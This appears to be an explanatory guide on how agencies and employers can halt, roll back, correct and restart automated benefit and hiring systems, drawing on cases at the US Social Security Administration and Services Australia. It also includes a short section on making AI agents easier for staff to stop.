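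In hiring, telling an applicant about a rejection and putting it into effect are nearly the same thing. An employer can hold rejection emails for a week with little harm to anyone. But if it keeps interviewing the applicants who passed, it may fill the posts before a recruiter reads the held applications.

### Switches, queues and copies

Stopping every effect would also stop new awards and renewals, so an agency needs a separate switch for each function, such as granting, renewing, reducing, suspending and cancelling. The program should check the switch immediately before it acts. If it checks only when it opens a case, cases opened before the halt will still go through.

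Programmers also have to choose what the program does if it can't read the switch. In that case, cancellations should stay off and existing payments should continue at their last amount.

Large systems often put jobs in a queue and carry them out later. If staff pause the queue, a restart will release every old job at once, including cancellations for people whose circumstances have since changed. If they delete it, they lose the easiest way to list who was affected. It is safer to move the jobs somewhere that staff can read them but the software can't run them.

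Letters need to be handled separately because a printing contractor may already have the file. Someone has to phone the contractor and, if the letters have gone out, send a correction.

Other organisations may hold copies of the results. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, describes a study of one supplier's hiring tool, which assessed 4 million applications to 150 employers. The tool sent each employer a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend". If the supplier switched off a faulty model, recruiters could still act on the labels they already had, so the supplier would need to tell every employer which ones to disregard. This matters more because the researchers found that such tools shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they applied.

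### Social Security drops a hold and keeps the check

A hold gives a check time to run, but an agency can remove either one without the other. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, began running an anti-fraud algorithm on all claims made by telephone, but it soon limited the algorithm to claims for retirement, survivors' and family benefits. The SSA held each of these claims for three days while the algorithm ran, and anyone it flagged had to prove their identity at an office.

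The agency ended the hold in mid-May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). By then it had received more than 110,000 claims under the policy. The algorithm had flagged fewer than 1 per cent, and only two claims had a high probability of fraud. Processing of retirement claims had slowed by 25 per cent, according to an internal document. The SSA kept the algorithm, and an official told Axios that it would flag only the most suspicious cases (*DOGE efforts face pushback at Social Security*, 2025). Separate checks on people changing their bank details by phone continued.

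If all 110,000 claims were held for three days, claimants waited a combined 330,000 days for a check that found two likely frauds. Holding only the flagged claims would have delayed fewer than 1,100 people. The algorithm could also have run while claims sat in the ordinary queue. Luhby reports in *Social Security drops controversial anti-fraud review amid growing claims backlog* that about 140,000 retirement claims had been pending for at least 60 days.

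Removing the hold could not have cleared that queue, because most of the increase came before the hold began. Pending claims had risen from fewer than 350,000 the previous September to nearly 600,000 in April. Luhby describes record numbers of applications and an agency that was reducing its staff by about 7,000.

The hold may have deterred fraudsters from applying. The SSA made a similar argument about its bank-detail checks, citing the fact that up to 72 per cent of people whose requests it flagged did not try again. Nextgov/FCW points out that some of them may have been real customers who gave up. The agency could find out by contacting a sample of those people.

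### Who can order a halt

It should be easier to stop a system than to restart it. For example, a duty manager could hold all cancellations for two working days because of one documented case that the software clearly got wrong. Meanwhile, staff would check 30 randomly chosen recent cancellations. If one in ten is wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one wrong cancellation. The head of the service could then extend the hold, but only the official legally responsible for the decisions could end it and restart the function.

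This rule will cause some false alarms. If the software cancels 100 payments a day, each worth $50 a day, a needless two-day hold costs at most $20,000. Halting new awards hurts applicants immediately, so the manager should first confirm that staff can take over, unless the software is doing something worse, such as paying the wrong people.

It helps to agree on what evidence would justify pausing or suspending a system before anyone depends on it. Staff at Services Australia (2025) use an internal form to record when they would pause a proposed tool, what results would make them suspend it, and how many people understand its rules from end to end. For two recruitment tools, staff wrote that they would pause only if they identified potential defects that needed investigation, and they left the other two answers blank. Both tools were still at the planning stage, so staff may have meant to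 answer later.

An automatic threshold can stop a function before anyone complains. Suppose the software handles 5,000 renewals a day and normally cancels about 100 (2 per cent). That number typically varies by about 10 either way, so chance alone would almost never trigger a threshold of 140. A fault that doubled cancellations would trigger it by mid-afternoon.

But if the fault cancelled payments to half of the 50 self-employed people in each day's cases, the daily total would rise only to about 124 cancelled payments. The agency would catch this only by counting self-employed people separately. Normally one of them loses a payment each day, so a stop triggered by six such losses in a day would go off by chance about once in eight years.

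### Checking that the halt worked

A screen that shows a function as "off" is weak evidence. Staff can test the halt in four ways:

1. Count the payments ended, staff dismissed or accounts closed since the halt, using the systems where those things happen.
2. Send an invented case through and confirm that it stops in the right place.
3. List every case that was in progress and find out where each one is now.
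4. Repeat the count after the next overnight run, payday and month-end, because some jobs run only then.

When Australian officials first paused automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments, they left the software running under one legal power, and it wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments. Counting cancellations separately for each legal power might have exposed this.

### What a rollback can restore

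A rollback needs earlier versions of everything that affects a decision, including the program, the rules and benefit rates, any AI model and its instructions, and the pass mark. Restoring last month's model will not fix a fault in a new pass mark.

An old version of the program may no longer be lawful. If benefit rates rose in April, returning to the March version in June would underpay everyone. Programmers can avoid this by storing rules separately from the rest of the code, each with the dates when it applies.

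Restoring old data is even riskier, because Monday's backup does not include Tuesday's applications or changes of address. The agency should normally leave the current data in place, correct the wrong entries, and use the backup only for comparison.

To find the people whom a fault affected, staff need a record of each decision, with:

- the facts the software used, as they stood at the time
- the versions of the rules, model and instructions, and the pass mark
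- the score and the decision
- the name of anyone who approved or changed it
- a reference for every letter, payment or other action that followed.

The original score needs to be kept because running an old case again may not reproduce it. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts.

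### Correcting what the software has already done

Even after an earlier version of the software is restored, missed payments and mistaken dismissals each need a corrective transaction, which is a new entry that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Accountants correct ledgers this way instead of erasing mistakes, so that anyone can later see both the error and the correction.

Suppose an agency wrongly cancels a benefit of $300 a week on 1 June and finds out three weeks later. It has to reinstate the award from 1 June, pay $900 in arrears, cancel any debt or penalty that followed, tell other organisations that acted on the cancellation, and write to the claimant. If it reinstates the award only from 22 June, the claimant is still $900 short even though the software is working again.

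Each correction also needs its own reference, linked to the original decision. If a computer crashes halfway through the payments and staff run the job again, the program can use these references to recognise the people it has already paid. Without them, it might pay some people twice, for a total of $1,800 each. This risk grows when an agency reverses thousands of decisions at once, so the agency should start with a small batch.

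After a wrongful dismissal, the employer has to restore the employment record before payroll can pay the missing wages. It also has to reopen accounts and correct what it told the tax authority and pension provider. Some effects, such as the loss of the employee's home, have no corrective transaction, and the employer can only compensate the employee for them.

### AI agents that act in several systems

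An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, often in several other programs. When an employee resigns, for example, an HR agent might close the personnel record, end the person's pay, disable their accounts, notify the pension provider and order a courier to collect the laptop. A halt after the third action leaves the person without pay or a login, while the pension provider still lists them as employed.

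The system that dismissed Ibrahim Diallo also sent orders to several programs, but in a fixed sequence that somebody could eventually trace. An agent may take different steps in each case, so staff can't work out what it did from its instructions alone. They need a log of its actions.

Several precautions make an agent easier to stop:

- Give it its own account in each system. Staff can then withdraw its access without locking out colleagues, and can tell its actions from theirs.
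- Put the stop outside the agent. It may not process a message telling it to stop until it has finished the current task, whereas a payroll system that refuses its login stops it immediately.
- Record each action before the agent attempts it and again when it succeeds. If the agent stops in between, staff know which action to check.
- Require a person's approval for anything without a reliable correction, such as an email telling an employee that they have lost their job.

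Staff also have to look for scheduled tasks and other agents that the first agent started, because these may have their own access. They then need to decide whether to finish or undo each half-completed case. If the employee did resign, a person should probably finish the remaining steps. If the agent misread a request for leave as a resignation, someone has to undo the first three steps.

### Deciding cases on paper

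Manual work starts with readable copies of the case files, of the kind an agency should require from a supplier. A spreadsheet listing the cases should also include contact details, the current payment and the next deadline. Paper forms should follow the order of the software's screens and carry reference numbers the agency has reserved.

Staff can then sort the cases by the date on which serious harm would begin if nobody decided them, and use legal deadlines to order the rest. Here are four invented cases:

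| Case | Days waiting | What happens without a decision | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claim from someone with no income | 1 | Rent due in three days | 1 |
| Application for home care | 8 | Relative providing care leaves in ten days | 2 |
| Request for a higher payment | 15 | Legal deadline in three weeks | 3 |
| Routine review | 40 | Payment continues | 4 |

Taking the oldest cases first would exactly reverse this order. Triage may unfairly favor people who can describe an emergency well. Asking everyone the same few factual questions, such as when their rent is due, reduces this problem.

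An agency should compare its usual manual workload with the one a halt would create. At the SSA, 5.8 per cent of initial pension and disability insurance claims needed manual processing in the 2021 financial year, down from 9.7 per cent two years earlier, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Manual Processes for Resource-intensive Workloads* (2023). If every claim needed it, this workload would be about 17 times as large. Manual entry also causes errors, and an earlier audit estimated $44 million in improper payments on manually processed retirement and survivors' claims.

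The SSA Office of the Inspector General also found that the agency had no continuous national count of some kinds of pending manual work. During a halt, staff should count the paper cases every day from the start, because no software will be counting them.

Borrowing staff can shift delays to the work they leave. In July 2025 the SSA began diverting field office employees to its phone lines, where average hold times had peaked at about two and a half hours in March, and the waits fell. But by December it was scheduling only 66 per cent of disability appointments within 28 days, down from nearly 90 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agency had also cut its workforce, so the transfer may explain only part of that decline.

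When the software returns, staff have to enter the paper decisions without creating duplicates:

1. Search by reference number, then by name and date of birth, because someone may have applied online before the halt and on paper during it.
2. Enter the result as a completed decision, dated when staff made it, with automatic letters and payments switched off.
3. Record any emergency payment so that the software does not pay it again.
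4. Check that the number of forms issued equals the number entered, cancelled or still open.

### How long it takes to reread job applications

Suppose a retailer receives 8,000 applications in 30 working days. It then discovers that its screening tool treated any career break as a failed requirement and wrongly screened out 2,400 people for posts that are still open. The retailer halts the tool. Its five recruiters can each read 60 applications a day, and they must now read all the new ones as well as the 2,400 old ones.

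New applications continue to arrive at about 267 a day, and the recruiters can read 300. That leaves 33 a day for the old applications, so the review takes 72 working days. Reading the old ones first would take 8 days, but 2,133 new applications would then be waiting, and clearing those would take another 64 days.

| Readers | Applications each reads per day | Working days to finish |
|---|---|---|
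| 5 | 50 | never |
| 5 | 60 | 72 |
| 6 | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 60 | 7 |

Five more readers would cut the review to about seven working days, using about 36 days of their time in total. Even one more would shorten it by more than two months. An employer, unlike a benefits agency, can also stop accepting applications. If the retailer closed its adverts for eight working days, five recruiters could read all the old applications without falling behind on new ones.

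The retailer should make no offers for the affected posts until the review ends. It also needs the decision records described earlier. If it rejected 7,000 people and can't tell which of them the career-break rule affected, five recruiters will need 210 working days to read all 7,000 applications.

Recruiters could read the applications for a single post by hand, although Nichol Bradford, who works on AI at SHRM, says they "can't go through thousands of applications". Huntress, a cybersecurity company, receives between 600 and more than 2,000 applications for each role, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*. Its recruiting manager fears losing good candidates after two weeks. Five people reading at the retailer's rate could get through 2,000 applications in seven working days, but they could not do so for several such roles at once.

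### Employers that have pulled back from hiring tools

Few employers have publicly explained why they withdrew a hiring tool and what replaced it. One of the best-documented cases is only a partial withdrawal. In December 2020 Services Australia advertised jobs at two middle grades and received about 18,000 applications. An outside firm chose candidates without a selection panel, using AI-assisted and automated techniques that included psychometric tests and self-recorded videos. In late 2021 the agency promoted 747 public servants. The Merit Protection Commissioner received 279 requests for review of this round and overturned 11 promotions, according to Government News.

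The Commissioner overturned just 11 of this round's promotions, but examined only those that somebody contested. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022) records that 866 people across the public service asked for a review that year and that the Commissioner overturned 12 promotions. This round accounted for about a third of the requests and 11 of the 12 reversals. Something had clearly gone wrong, but we can't tell from these numbers whether the AI or the missing panel was the cause.

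These reviews corrected some promotions but could not halt the tool. The Commissioner compares the candidates' merits without examining the recruitment process. The result binds the agency and can move a promotion from one person to another. Only permanent public servants could apply for a review, and they had 14 days to do so, which excluded outside applicants whom the process had wrongly rejected. Coade (2022) reports in *Spike in promotion review requests forces Services Australia to cough up cash* that the requests also overwhelmed a team of two, and that Services Australia agreed to fund two more posts. That seems fair, since the agency's own process had created the work.

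By August 2024, staff panels were to assess recorded interviews, and no tool could be the only method of assessment, according to Services Australia's *Consideration of Recruitment Tools, Vervoe and CriteriaCorp* (2024). Staff had also turned off some AI features in a skills test, such as one that measured how quickly candidates responded, but they still used machine learning to score the test. The paper does not attribute these changes to the overturned promotions.

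After the software scores the answers, staff may check 20 of the highest, 20 of the lowest and some in between. Checking the extremes is useful, but many wrongly rejected candidates are likely to be just below the pass mark, so the sample should include plenty of them. The same paper requests blanket approval of similar tools, which would remove a chance to refuse a bad one.

One team at Google bypassed the usual hiring process instead of withdrawing it. Bloomberg's *Google’s AI team tells job seekers its HR filters are unreliable* (2026) describes a form that sent applications directly to Google DeepMind's AI safety researchers. In an accompanying document, the researchers warned of a "non-trivial probability" that the normal system would wrongly screen out a CV. Google denied that its systems do this and said the form let applicants skip recruiter review. Either way, a bypass helps only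 people who hear about it, and the researchers asked readers of the document not to share it widely.

Companies may be retreating from automation more broadly. John Vlastelica, who runs a hiring consultancy, told Fortune (2025) that many of the large companies he works with want a more human approach. But he sells advice on hiring, and his impression does not show which tools any of them switched off.

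### Restarting in stages

Before a corrected system decides new cases, staff should test it on the cases it got wrong and on closed cases like those used to test a substitute model. If the software scores people with an AI model, staff should run each case several times, because the result may vary.

Next, the agency runs the software alongside staff on new cases, with only the staff's decisions taking effect. This reveals problems that old cases can't, such as a changed format in wage data. It doesn't test whether the right letter goes out or the right payment arrives, so the agency also needs small batches of real cases to check that. It should choose them at random, because a batch of simple cases would make the software look better than it is.

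An agency that receives 1,000 cases a day might use these stages and stop criteria:

| Stage | Cases | What staff check | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 500, plus those the fault affected | All | The original fault appears again |
| New cases without effect | 300 a day for 5 days | All, against their own decisions | The software makes more serious errors than staff |
| Small batches | 50 a day for 5 days | All, before they take effect | Any wrong refusal or cancellation, until someone explains it |
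| Larger batches | 250 a day for 10 days | All refusals and a sample of the rest | The same fault occurs twice |

Managers should write down these criteria before they see the results, when they are less tempted to excuse an error. The second stage compares the software with staff because staff also make mistakes, and a demand for no mistakes would keep the software off forever.

Small batches can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 500 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 250 cases, so the automatic thresholds need to stay on after the restart. The agency should also leave the old queue out of the early batches and check whether people's circumstances have changed before processing it.

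Each batch has to reach its last step before the agency starts a larger one. For cancellations like those Australia restarted, that takes about five weeks per batch. The staff who decide cases by hand should stay available until the larger batches have finished, because the agency will need them again if those batches fail.
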